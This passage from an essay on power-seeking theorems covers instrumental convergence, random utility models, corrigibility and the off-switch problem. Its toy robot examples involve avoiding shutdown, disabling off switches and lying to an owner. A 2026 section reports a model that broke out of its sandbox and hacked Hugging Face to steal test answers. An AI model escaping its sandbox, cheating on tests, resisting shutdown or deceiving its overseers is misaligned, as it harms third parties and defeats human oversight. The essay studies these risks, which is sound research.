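The vanishing result also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the robot can bring about any history it chooses. Suppose instead that the lamp is faulty and is lit or dark with equal probability after any command. A robot that has shut down still sees "dead" every time, and the log still records its commands.

Suppose a robot has one choice left, between two commands, and the utilities of its possible histories are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the robot has shut down, each command leads to one history for certain, so the robot can pick the better of two random utilities, which is 2/3 on average. If the robot is on, each command leads to one of two equally likely histories, so the command's expected utility is the average of two random utilities. These averages tend to be closer to 1/2 than single utilities are, so the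 robot gains less by choosing between them.

The better of two independent values with mean 1/2 is on average 1/2 plus half the expected gap between them. The expected gap is 1/3 for two single values and 7/30 for two averages, so the robot can expect

- 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 after shutdown;
- 1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60, or about 0.62, after staying on.

Shutdown is the better choice with probability 71/120, or about 59%. With three commands left, the expected value is 8/9 for shutdown and roughly 0.72 for staying on. Shutdown is then better about nine times in ten, even though only eight histories can follow it and 64 can follow staying on. The number of histories matters less than how much control the robot has over which one occurs.

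The robot in this example has a clear tendency to shut down, although Turner expected no clear tendency in environments that involve chance. The tendency arises because the robot always sees the same thing after shutdown, which makes shutdown the more predictable branch. If the lamp worked and the log recorded random noise after shutdown, the robot would more often prefer to stay on.

Gallow proves a more general version of this result. The basic assumptions are that the values of different worlds are independent of each other and symmetrically distributed around the same expected value. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, however uncertain their results, because the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative.

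With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. Gallow shows this under the further assumption that every world's value follows the same normal distribution. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for one with two equally likely results, and 0.5 for one with four. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of the available acts, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts with different spreads have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being best.

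This explains why the faulty lamp produces a tendency even though each certain option beats each uncertain option exactly half the time. The robot with one command left compares four options, two certain and two uncertain, and the best of the four is more likely to be a certain one. Having few options limits how strong the effect can be for Sia. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

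Whether random history utilities favour certainty also depends on the shape of the distribution. They do under a uniform or normal distribution, but not under every symmetric prior. Suppose that the robot with one command left values a single history at 1 and all the others at 0. Two histories can follow shutdown and four can follow staying on, so the history it values is twice as likely to be among those that follow staying on. If it is, the robot will stay on for an even chance of getting it.

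Based on these results, Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list. Better reasoning and new technology tend to make the future harder to predict, so a preference for certainty is, if anything, a reason to avoid them. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the tendencies that do exist at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would lead to catastrophe by default.

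This negative conclusion depends largely on assuming that the values of different worlds are independent. If we learn that Sia greatly values a world in which she goes left and gets coffee, we learn nothing about how she values going right and getting coffee. An agent that wants coffee, however, values both worlds highly for the same reason. Independence across grand worlds makes Sia's preferences arbitrary in the same way as those given by a random utility function over histories. Gallow has shown that instrumental rationality alone implies little, but agents whose preferences group histories by their results may still behave as Bostrom expected.

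### Preferences about both actions and results

A real agent might care about both results and what it does. We can model this by giving the robot's three final states random values and adding, for each of the 16 possible action sequences, w times an independent random number. The lamp works again, so each action sequence produces exactly one history, and the added part is a random history utility with weight w. Shutdown is best with probability 1/3 when w is 0, and with probability close to 1/2 when w is so large that the final states hardly matter.

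To calculate what happens in between, it is convenient to draw the random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that economists use in models of choice. The probability that a particular action sequence is best is then proportional to exp(v/w), where v is the value of the final state it leads to. Eight sequences end with the robot dead, four with the lamp lit and four with it dark. If the values of these states are D, L and K, then

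P(shut down) = 8e^(D/w) / (8e^(D/w) + 4e^(L/w) + 4e^(K/w)) = 2p / (1 + p),

where p is e^(D/w) divided by the sum of e^(D/w), e^(L/w) and e^(K/w).

Over all permutations of the final states' values, p averages 1/3, because each state gets each value equally often. The curve 2p/(1 + p) bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its height at the average p, which is (2/3)/(4/3) = 1/2. So for every w, the robot is at least as likely to stay on as to shut down. The table gives the probabilities when the final states have values 2, 1 and 0 in a random order.

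| Weight of the action preferences (w) | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| very large | 0.50 |

The conclusion does not require a Gumbel distribution. Suppose a robot that stays on performs the commands it likes best and accepts whatever lamp state results. It then gets its favourite of eight sequences plus the value of one randomly valued state, as does a robot that shuts down, so neither has an advantage. But the robot that stays on can also choose commands it likes slightly less to reach a lamp state it prefers, and this option can only help it.

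In this model, the tendency to stay on vanishes only when results have no weight, but it can become very weak well before that. At w = 1, the robot stays on 55% of the time, which is hardly enough to support a confident prediction.

The calculation agrees with Tarsney's conjecture that agents with unknown attitudes to their own actions might still favour power on balance. Tarsney leaves a full treatment for later work, and the lamp model covers only cases where the values of actions and results are independent and are added together.

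The results Tarsney proves concern agents that care only about final outcomes. Tarsney models a "random agent", an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a symmetric prior. The prior must give some probability to every region of possible utility functions and zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. The agent moves through a decision tree, where each position offers a set of lotteries over outcomes, and the agent's later choices determine which lottery it gets. Tarsney compares the power of two positions in four ways.

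| Type of power | When position A has more power than position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside the range that A offers | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
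| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose A than B |

The result for interiority is the strongest. If B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, then A contains a version of the agent's favourite lottery in B with a little probability shifted from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will therefore choose A. It will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach A, if the risk is small enough.

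Tarsney uses these definitions, with some idealisation, to derive several of the usual instrumental goals. A robot that survives could do nothing and get whatever lottery its death would have produced, so survival offers at least as much power as death in the sense of inclusion. An agent that receives free information could ignore it, so the information never removes an option. Money, energy and computing power might widen the agent's range in every direction, as interiority requires, if they help with every goal it might have.

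Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because the extra lotteries may be of no use. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power by this definition. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and the two choices are equally likely.

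Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and perhaps none of the four definitions applies to them. As the example of the two control panels showed, no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents choose. Tarsney expects the results to be most useful where an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome for certain) or something close to it. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximiser. We might learn little from the results in a world where many powerful parties compete and pursuing power is risky.

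These definitions also depend on what counts as an outcome. A surviving robot can get the same lottery as a dead one only if outcomes do not record whether the robot survived. If every outcome is a complete action-observation history, no history that follows shutdown can also follow staying on, so inclusion and interiority never apply to that choice. Permuted inclusion still applies, and the two choices in the original lamp example give equal power by the relabelling in Turner's proof. Tarsney's strongest theorem holds for agents that care only about where they end up.

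### Simple goals and complicated ones

Turner's count gives each permuted variant the same weight, however long its description is. Readers of the post on action-observation histories asked what would happen under a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. In a common version, each extra bit in the shortest program for a goal halves the goal's probability.

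Rohin Shah replied that the conclusions would probably still hold. Turner's theorems show that each goal that does not favour power has many variants that do. One can describe a variant by taking the description of the original goal and adding an instruction to relabel the outcomes. Shah thought this instruction would add only a small, fixed number of bits.

The person who had raised the question pointed out that the instruction must also specify which of the N variants is meant, and this takes about log₂ N bits. If everything else in the instruction takes c bits, the total probability of the variants, compared with that of the original goal, is

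N × 2^−(c + log₂ N) = 2^−c.

The lower probability of each variant cancels out the number of variants. In the lamp example with observation histories, shutdown has eight variants for every goal that favours it, but specifying one of them takes three bits, which divides its probability by eight. Shah accepted the correction. He now thought the argument guaranteed only that goals favouring power were a little less probable than the others, and he did not expect the guarantee to be close to the true figure.

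His critic then argued that c could not be small. The instruction must describe the environment and include a way to check which relabellings have the required effect, and this would take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. The guarantee would then be weaker than one part in 2¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. Shah withdrew his original claim. The objection defeats this proof but leaves open whether simple goals tend to favour power, since there may be many short goals that do so and that nobody would find by relabelling others.

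Turner thought that a simplicity prior would change the numbers for history utilities but not the general conclusion. For any action, one can write a fairly short utility function that gives 1 if the agent takes that action at a particular time and 0 otherwise. It is also easy to reward a sequence of actions by naming them. Turner challenged a sceptical reader to write a reward function over states for Pac-Man that made the best policy begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such reward functions exist, but they seem much harder to write down.

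The reader replied that few of the goals that depend on an agent's actions are simple. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of n actions, with two possibilities for each, takes about n bits. That is about 3 bits for the lamp robot's three commands and 1,000 bits for 1,000 commands, while "the lamp is lit at the end" stays the same length. But "always press off" and "shut down at once" also stay short however long the episode lasts. A simplicity prior would therefore give substantial weight both to goals about results and to regular patterns of action, and little weight to any particular irregular sequence. Whether the robot would more often stay on depends on the language used to measure length, and neither side calculated this.

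Turner and the reader agreed on more than this exchange suggests. The reader wanted to weight each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, using simplicity as a rough guide. Turner also expected the goals people would want to give an agent to be highly structured, and so expected instrumental convergence in practice even though it is absent for most unstructured goals.

### How finely we describe the world

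Every count so far assumes a fixed list of possible outcomes, and a different list can give a different answer. Turner noted that even goals about states can behave like goals about action-observation histories. If the laws of physics are reversible and the agent observes the complete state of the world, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. A description of every atom's position might therefore record everything the agent has done. In such a world, no choice leads to more final states than another, so the tendency to keep options open disappears even for an agent that cares only about the final state. Turner added that reversible physics alone does not produce this effect if the agent observes only part of the state.

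Thorstad shows that redescribing shutdown can also reverse the count. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down. Each room contains several states and shutdown is only one, so most reward functions favour entering a room. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each correspond to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem of Turner and colleagues then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

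The same thing happens to the lamp robot. With one dead state and two living ones, shutdown is best with probability 1/3. If we replace the dead state with ten dream states and give all twelve states independent random values, the robot goes to Dreamland with probability 10/12.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who relies on the theorem. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because we could teach artificial agents about Dreamland and they would choose to go there. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike, an answer for which Thorstad has considerable sympathy. But if an agent would treat a large network of harmless states much as it treats a single shutdown state, we cannot infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown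 is a single state.

Accepting the first conclusion is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. The theorem is about goals drawn from all the ways of assigning values to a given list of states. Adding Dreamland changes the list, and therefore which goals we are counting, but not the goal of a robot that already exists. A robot whose goal is for the lamp to be lit has no more reason to count sheep than it had to shut down, so telling it about Dreamland would not make it safe.

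The second conclusion is harder to avoid. Suppose that all ten dream states share one random value between 0 and 1, adjusted separately for each by at most 0.05 up or down. The robot then goes to Dreamland with probability about 37%, close to the original 1/3. Under a symmetric prior, the values of all twelve states can be similar, but two dream states cannot be more similar in value to each other than to a lit lamp. To get the lower figure, we have to assume which differences the agent is likely to care about, and the theorem does not supply that information.

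The same reasoning applies to the vanishing result. Logging three useless commands after shutdown divides one shutdown state into eight histories, just as the ten ways of counting sheep divide Dreamland. If it is implausible that a choice of ways to count sheep would make Dreamland attractive to most agents, it is also implausible that a choice of commands with no effect would make shutdown as attractive as staying on.

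## Does the result defeat instrumental convergence?

Shah wrote his 2018 post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, against an argument he used to hear often. In that argument, a superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality and so meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. This means we can model it as an expected-utility maximiser, so it will pursue the usual instrumental goals and kill us all. The last step fails because, under the function u_π, a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility. But this objection may not affect other arguments for instrumental convergence.

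### The objection premise by premise

Written out in full, the triviality objection runs:

1. Capable agents maximise some utility function.
2. A utility function may assign any value to any action-observation history.
3. Every deterministic policy, including one that leads straight to shutdown, maximises some function of this kind.
4. Random functions of this kind do not favour survival or power overall.
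5. So nothing follows about whether capable agents will seek power.

The objector takes premise 1 from the other side and accepts it only for the sake of argument. Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the premise. If so, any attempt to derive power-seeking from coherence fails one step earlier, at premise 1.

Premise 2 is correct if "may" means only that the mathematics allows it. Shah describes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices. With ten outcomes, we could list what the agent picks from each of the 45 possible pairs or, if its preferences are transitive, just rank the ten. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent meets the theorem's conditions, ten numbers are still enough to describe all its choices. The numbers can be anything, and the outcomes can be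 histories. Someone could also read premise 2 as claiming that a real agent is as likely to have one utility function over histories as any other. The theorem does not support that claim.

Premise 3 has been proved, but premise 4 depends on the assumptions behind Turner's result. Premise 4 holds for the lamp robot if the log keeps recording useless commands after shutdown, but if the log stops, most variants favour staying on. The objection does not need premise 4, because premise 3 already implies that premise 1 is compatible with any behaviour. Premise 4 adds only that premise 1 does not make power-seeking more likely.

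The conclusion is correct if it means that nothing follows from premise 1 alone. Shah shows this by considering a world without chance, where the theorem's conditions require little more than transitive preferences. A dangerous AI system would presumably still be dangerous there, but nobody could derive the danger from transitivity.

The same gap appears in the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe for no reason. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm from the mistake is a stubbed toe. Shah thinks the warning applies to functions that are wrong about some high-level matter, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Such functions are a small and unusual part of the space of history utilities.

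If the conclusion means that nothing follows from everything we know about capable agents, the premises do not support it. We may have reasons unrelated to coherence to expect capable agents to have particular preferences.

### Which version of the thesis is at stake

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines two claims, as Thorstad points out, and the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs a stronger one. Thorstad gives each a name:

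- **Goal Realization:** some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The vanishing result is most relevant to Goal Realization. If "a wide range of goals" means most variants of every history utility, then survival is not a convergent goal for the original lamp robot. But Bostrom's examples were goals such as making paperclips and calculating digits of pi. Survival and resources help with many goals of that sort, and the existence of other utility functions does not change that.

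Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents, so we need to know which agents there will be. Thorstad has a further reason for separating it from Goal Realization. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also values things such as fairness and the welfare of others. An expected-utility maximiser would rob the bank if that served its utility function best, but the function has to include everything it cares about. Arguments for instrumental convergence usually consider one goal at a time, so they can show that power helps an agent get coffee without showing that an agent with other concerns would seek power.

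Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how much weight the agent gives those other concerns. Suppose each cup of coffee is worth 1 to the coffee robot, and seizing the near café by force would raise its chance of getting coffee from 0.6 to 0.95. A robot that cares only about coffee will seize the café. A robot that also counts harm to the staff as −1 will not, because the expected gain is only 0.35. But if that second robot has an order for ten cups, the expected gain rises to 3.5, which outweighs the harm, and it will seize the café too.

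Thorstad distinguishes two ways in which an agent's values could be this badly wrong. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment, as our robot would if it counted the harm to the staff as −0.1. In "rapid swamping", the agent values something else so much that the amount it could get outweighs the harm, as with the ten cups. The triviality objection does not help us decide how likely either is.

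Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not show that an AI system would try to disempower humanity. The theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown, which would explain why we could not easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad finds little argument for this.

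I think Thorstad separates avoiding shutdown from disempowering people a little too cleanly. If people keep trying to switch a system off, a lasting way to stop them is to take away their ability to do so. An agent with harmless goals might then have a reason to disempower people. Thorstad allows that the argument would succeed if agents saw full disempowerment as necessary for avoiding shutdown, but that is another substantive premise.

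### What remains for agents that care about results

Shah has suggested writing the argument from coherence as two implications:

? ⟹ coherent preferences over states of the world

coherent preferences over states of the world ⟹ convergent instrumental goals

Shah objects that nobody has supplied the missing step in the argument. He would accept an additional reason, for example that people will want agents with goals, or that training on many tasks will produce a general ability to pursue goals. But he says that such a reason would already lead him to expect goal-directed behaviour, so the construction of u_π would no longer matter.

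An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gives one example of the lower implication. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes it as a universe divided into regions, where an agent has preferences about the state of each region and moves resources between them to maximise total utility.

Suppose an agent values each lit lamp in a workshop at 1, and each unit of energy lights one lamp. A garden where people live holds ten units of energy. If the agent is indifferent to the garden, it gains 10 by draining the garden's energy. If each unit left in the garden is worth 2 to the agent, it leaves the garden alone. A robot that only twitches gains nothing from extra energy, so it falls outside the model, as a reader of Shah's post pointed out. The conclusion holds only if the agent can turn resources into something it values and does not care too much about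 where they come from.

Whether an agent seeks resources also depends on the actions available to it. Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that would try to get more computing power. Real chess programs now play far better than any human, but as another reader observed, we haven't seen them kill other programs on the same computer to free up memory. These programs choose only among legal moves and model only the board, so taking memory is not one of their options.

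A third reader described how a chess program might still come to take resources from other programs. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close some programs to free up space. Suppose a chess program that learns from its games happens to search very widely in the opening and uses up the memory, so the operating system closes other programs. The chess program then has more memory, evaluates positions better and wins more often, so training strengthens the habit. This can happen even if the chess program has no information about other programs. The scenario is speculative, but it shows that a system may acquire resources without planning to.

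Kosoy and Shah disagreed about whether assuming general intelligence would complete the argument for instrumental convergence. Shah's example was Google Maps, which plans routes well without pursuing instrumental goals. Kosoy replied that Google Maps uses a map people have given it, whereas a generally intelligent agent builds its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would imply that the usual instrumental goals are useful. This is a good argument that such an agent would know that power is useful, but not that it would seek it. Shah had already described an agent that predicts the world accurately but whose predictions have no effect on what it does. Such an agent may never be worth building, but then the argument depends on what people choose to build as well as on intelligence.

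A middle position is that coherence strengthens goals an agent already has. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts accepted that advanced AI systems need not be coherent or goal-directed, but still expected some pressure towards both if a system starts with at least a little goal-directedness. Suppose a robot wants coffee but has a habit of turning left at every third junction, which makes it late. It has a reason to drop the habit unless it also cares about turning left, in which case dropping the habit would be a loss by the robot's own standards and coherence gives it no reason to change.

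Shah found this line of argument interesting because it might explain how a system goes from weakly having goals to strongly having them. He thought the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, was weaker.

### The exchange of 2026

Yudkowsky resumed the dispute under Shah's post in the second half of 2026, when he could point to a recent incident. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off. Instead of solving the test, the model broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before the admission reported in Moon (2026), *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*.

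Yudkowsky's comment began with a version of the pizza trades that used fruit instead, then turned to how agents are shaped in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles. Natural selection does the same, which is why most animals behave as though they could rank the things they want. An objector may say that an agent could have an "infinite preference" for histories that contain circular trades. Yudkowsky answered that training would eliminate such preferences, along with preferences for running around and wasting energy. He thought this was why the Hugging Face break-in succeeded, since a system with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to hack its way out.

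Steven Byrnes replied that the argument needs both a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes and an argument that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will show the dangerous instrumental behaviour. Byrnes read Shah as saying only that the first part cannot be left out. An agent might, for example, want to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and satisfying that desire perfectly would not lead it to seek power.

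Byrnes thought that Yudkowsky's comment gave a perfectly good reason to expect powerful AI systems to care about outcomes. Developers already train AI systems on results, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether the answer is right. By default, Byrnes very strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out systems that also care about other things, and Byrnes considers this possibility important for the technical problem of making powerful AI safe. He suspected that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had assumed without argument that such systems would care about outcomes, and that this was a real oversight rather than a simplification for beginners.

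Byrnes seems to me to be right about the logic. Yudkowsky's reply relies on facts about training environments, which appear in neither the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem nor the story about fruit. It plausibly supplies the extra premise Shah asked for, but it is less plausible as a claim about *all* arbitrary preferences. Such a preference does not have to be infinite, and it may have no effect on performance during training. If two routes to the café are equally long, grading the robot on coffee does not penalise a preference for the one with more left turns.

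Another commenter thought the body of the post made a valid point, but objected that the title was false and had misled many people. Shah himself had set reward maximisation aside as a separate problem, and developers are now training AI systems to approximately maximise reward. Byrnes defended the title, arguing that the usual coherence arguments concern whether an agent does well by its own preferences, whatever they are, and cannot prove that it pursues goals in the world. If "better" means better by some measure that depends only on future outcomes, we can derive goal-directed behaviour, but the derivation is then partly circular.

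The commenter answered that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide class of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that critics who want to narrow the term should offer another name for the whole class. Byrnes replied that the term had always covered the claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers, but not the prediction that developers will keep training agents to steer towards outcomes.

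An earlier reviewer of the post had raised a similar difficulty. The reviewer counted among coherence arguments the observation that nobody will agree to give away unlimited money for nothing. Shah replied that this is not a theorem, and that he might give someone all his money because he trusted them to spend it better or valued their happiness.

Calling the prediction about training "coherence" may lead readers to think it has been proved mathematically, when it needs evidence like any other prediction.

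Byrnes gave an example of coherence failing when people do not care about what one would expect. In a school lesson with a pretend stock market, the pupils all want to make the prices show their favourite silly numbers, and none of them cares about finishing with a lot of fake money, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The reply was that these pupils would quickly run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently.

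Both sides have a point, because whether the pupils have a reason to make money depends on what exactly they want. A pupil who simply enjoys placing absurd orders needs only enough money for the next order. But a pupil who wants the price to read 666 when the bell rings needs enough money to move it there, and so has a reason to take the easy profits first. Although this goal is silly, it concerns a result that money helps to bring about.

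### Random goals and real systems

Instrumental convergence could hold for outcome utilities while history utilities, which vastly outnumber them, show no tendency to favour seeking power. It would not follow that AI systems are probably safe, because training does not draw a system's preferences at random from all history utilities.

A utility function drawn at random over histories is a very poor model of a system that does anything useful. Suppose an errand requires 20 correct choices between two actions, nothing in the environment is random, and every history has an independent random value. Each sequence of actions is equally likely to be the best, so a robot that maximises this utility has about a one in a million chance of completing the errand. If we see a robot fetch coffee reliably, we can be practically certain that its preferences did not come from such a draw.

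The model also makes it impossible to learn from experience. Even after the robot had completed a thousand errands, its next move would still be a coin toss under the model, and nobody who had watched the robot would accept that prediction.

Random outcome utilities are not much better. They make a robot as likely to aim to put the coffee in the sink as on the desk, and a developer would notice this before selling it. Even if we accepted the random history model, it would offer little reassurance, because it gives the lamp robot an even chance of refusing to shut down, and a powerful machine that acts at random is also unsafe.

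Thorstad calls the general problem "designer neutrality". A theorem that assumes almost nothing about the people who design AI systems may describe what would happen if they used no judgment, when we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. Thorstad aims this criticism at results that predict power-seeking, but it applies equally to results that predict its absence.

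Thorstad makes a related point about permuted variants, which rearrange the values an agent assigns to different states. An agent might value being shut down at 3 and every other state at between 0 and 2. Most permuted variants of these values favour staying on. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the number of variants that favour staying on must matter in some other way. Thorstad says the most natural suggestion is that the agent is lucky, because it could easily have had one of the other variants if we had designed or trained it slightly differently.

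Thorstad doubts that it could. Suppose Thorstad can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these results at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Such people may have existed, but it is hard to believe that a slightly different upbringing would have made Thorstad one of them. If we add blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them. But adding crimes to the list does not make Thorstad more likely to become a criminal.

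A trained system's values similarly have causes, which a list of rearrangements leaves out, including a list of rearranged histories. It is hard to think of a training process that could easily have produced a jumbled variant of "the lamp is lit at the end" instead of the original.

Thorstad is more optimistic than this argument requires. He expects a superintelligent system to learn easily that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models understand such things, he reports asking GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

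The Hugging Face incident shows why such answers are weak evidence about behaviour. A much more capable model, with its guardrails off, broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test, though it may well have been able to explain what was wrong with doing so. The incident fell far short of an attempt to disempower anyone, so it does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It is not an example of a random permutation either, since the break-in makes sense as a way to score well on the test. That explanation is much more specific than any that a count of utility functions could give.

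### Turner's later warnings

Turner's view of the theorems changed over time. In an early discussion under Shah's post, a reader asked whether the argument for catastrophe needed the extra premise that the reward function is typical, and Turner agreed that it did. People could object that designers do not draw reward functions from the distribution in the theorems, but Turner thought this did not matter much, because people could still learn a lot from the work about the underlying pressures of optimisation.

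Turner's post comparing observation histories with action-observation histories now opens with a warning that he added later. The post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which Turner now calls a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works. Turner argues that in many cases a reward acts more like a learning rate for a particular piece of experience, because it helps determine how strongly training changes the system in response to what it has just done.

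Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward whenever it puts a cup on the desk. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. That alone does not give the robot a copy of the reward function or a wish to maximise it. The robot might come to want coffee on the desk, or to like carrying cups, or just to follow a familiar route at three o'clock. The theorems count the reward functions whose *optimal* policies avoid shutdown. To apply them to trained systems, we would have to assume that training finds an optimal policy or gives the system the reward function as its goal.

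Turner listed some of these limits in the original post. The theorems assume an agent whose policy is optimal or extremely close to it, and they do not account for how people write reward functions in practice. The later warning applies even to a perfectly chosen reward function. It affects the vanishing result as much as the results that favour survival, since both describe the best behaviour for a given utility function and do not explain how a system comes to have that function.

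## Preferences over histories that are neither arbitrary nor only about outcomes

People have preferences about histories, such as not wanting to lie to get a job. The usual example of an agent with a history utility is a robot that only twitches, which makes the whole class look silly. We can call the human example a process preference, because it is about how an agent acts or how events unfold, and not only about how things end.

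Process preferences matter for AI safety because people want to be able to switch AI systems off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change its goals. Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* uses a fuller definition, in which a corrigible system also repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and neither presses the switch itself nor persuades anyone else to press it. It seems very hard to get all this from a utility function that scores only the final state.

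### A utility that protects the off switch

Turner's *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* shows the difficulty with a small example. Suppose a robot can end its errand in room A, B or C, and a person is about to correct it so that it ends in A. The robot can accept the correction, or disable it and choose any room. If its utility R depends only on the room, accepting gives it R(A), while disabling gives it the highest of R(A), R(B) and R(C), which is never worse. If we want accepting to be at least as good whichever room the person chooses, all three rooms must have the same value, and then the robot has no reason to do anything.

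We could instead let the final state record whether the person corrected the robot, and rank every state with a correction above every state without one. The robot would then accept correction, but if the person wasn't going to correct it, the robot would try to manipulate them into doing so.

A comment under Turner's post gives a history utility that avoids both problems, and credits it to a member of an online AI research group:

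- u(h) = 0 if the agent disables its off switch at any point in the history h;
- u(h) = R(final state) otherwise, where R is always positive.

Suppose the coffee robot's R is 10 if there is coffee on the desk and 1 if there isn't. The robot will get the coffee unless its owner switches it off, which has a 30% chance of happening. The robot could tell the owner a lie that reduces this chance to 5%.

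| What the robot does | Expected utility, scoring only the final state | Expected utility with the off-switch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Disables the switch | 10 | 0 |
| Lies to the owner | 9.55 | 9.55 |

The rule removes the robot's reason to disable the switch, however much the coffee is worth. It also gives the robot no reason to seek shutdown, since a history in which the owner switches it off gets no bonus. A random utility function over histories would have either property only by luck, but this one takes just two lines to write down.

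But the robot still lies. The comment acknowledges that manipulation can remain optimal, and calls the rule "hacky" because it simply prohibits the bad action. The rule also gives the robot no reason to repair a switch that breaks by itself, because a robot with a broken switch can expect 10 instead of 7.3. And the rule prohibits paying a passer-by to cut the wire only if the designer thought to count that as disabling the switch.

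The obvious remedy is to prohibit more actions, which one reader of Byrnes's post compared to a chess program that cannot make an illegal move. The rules of chess are simple enough to program in advance, but the list of prohibitions might have to grow with the agent's abilities, because a more capable agent can think of more sophisticated ways to get round its owner.

Another reader thought Turner had shown why such prohibitions might be necessary. Turner's impossibility result applies to utility functions that score only the final state, and what people want from a corrigible agent largely concerns the methods it uses to reach that state.

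In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) develops a more complete version of this approach. The utility function has five separate parts, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower part cannot make up for a loss on a higher one. If a lie lowers our robot's utility by 100 and the coffee can never add more than 10, the robot will not lie to get the coffee. Without that limit on the value of the task, a large enough order of coffee could outweigh the lie. Nayebi proves that an agent of this kind is corrigible in a simple game with an off switch, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The guarantee still depends on each part measuring what its name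 suggests, and a measure of deference is much harder to define than the act of cutting a wire.

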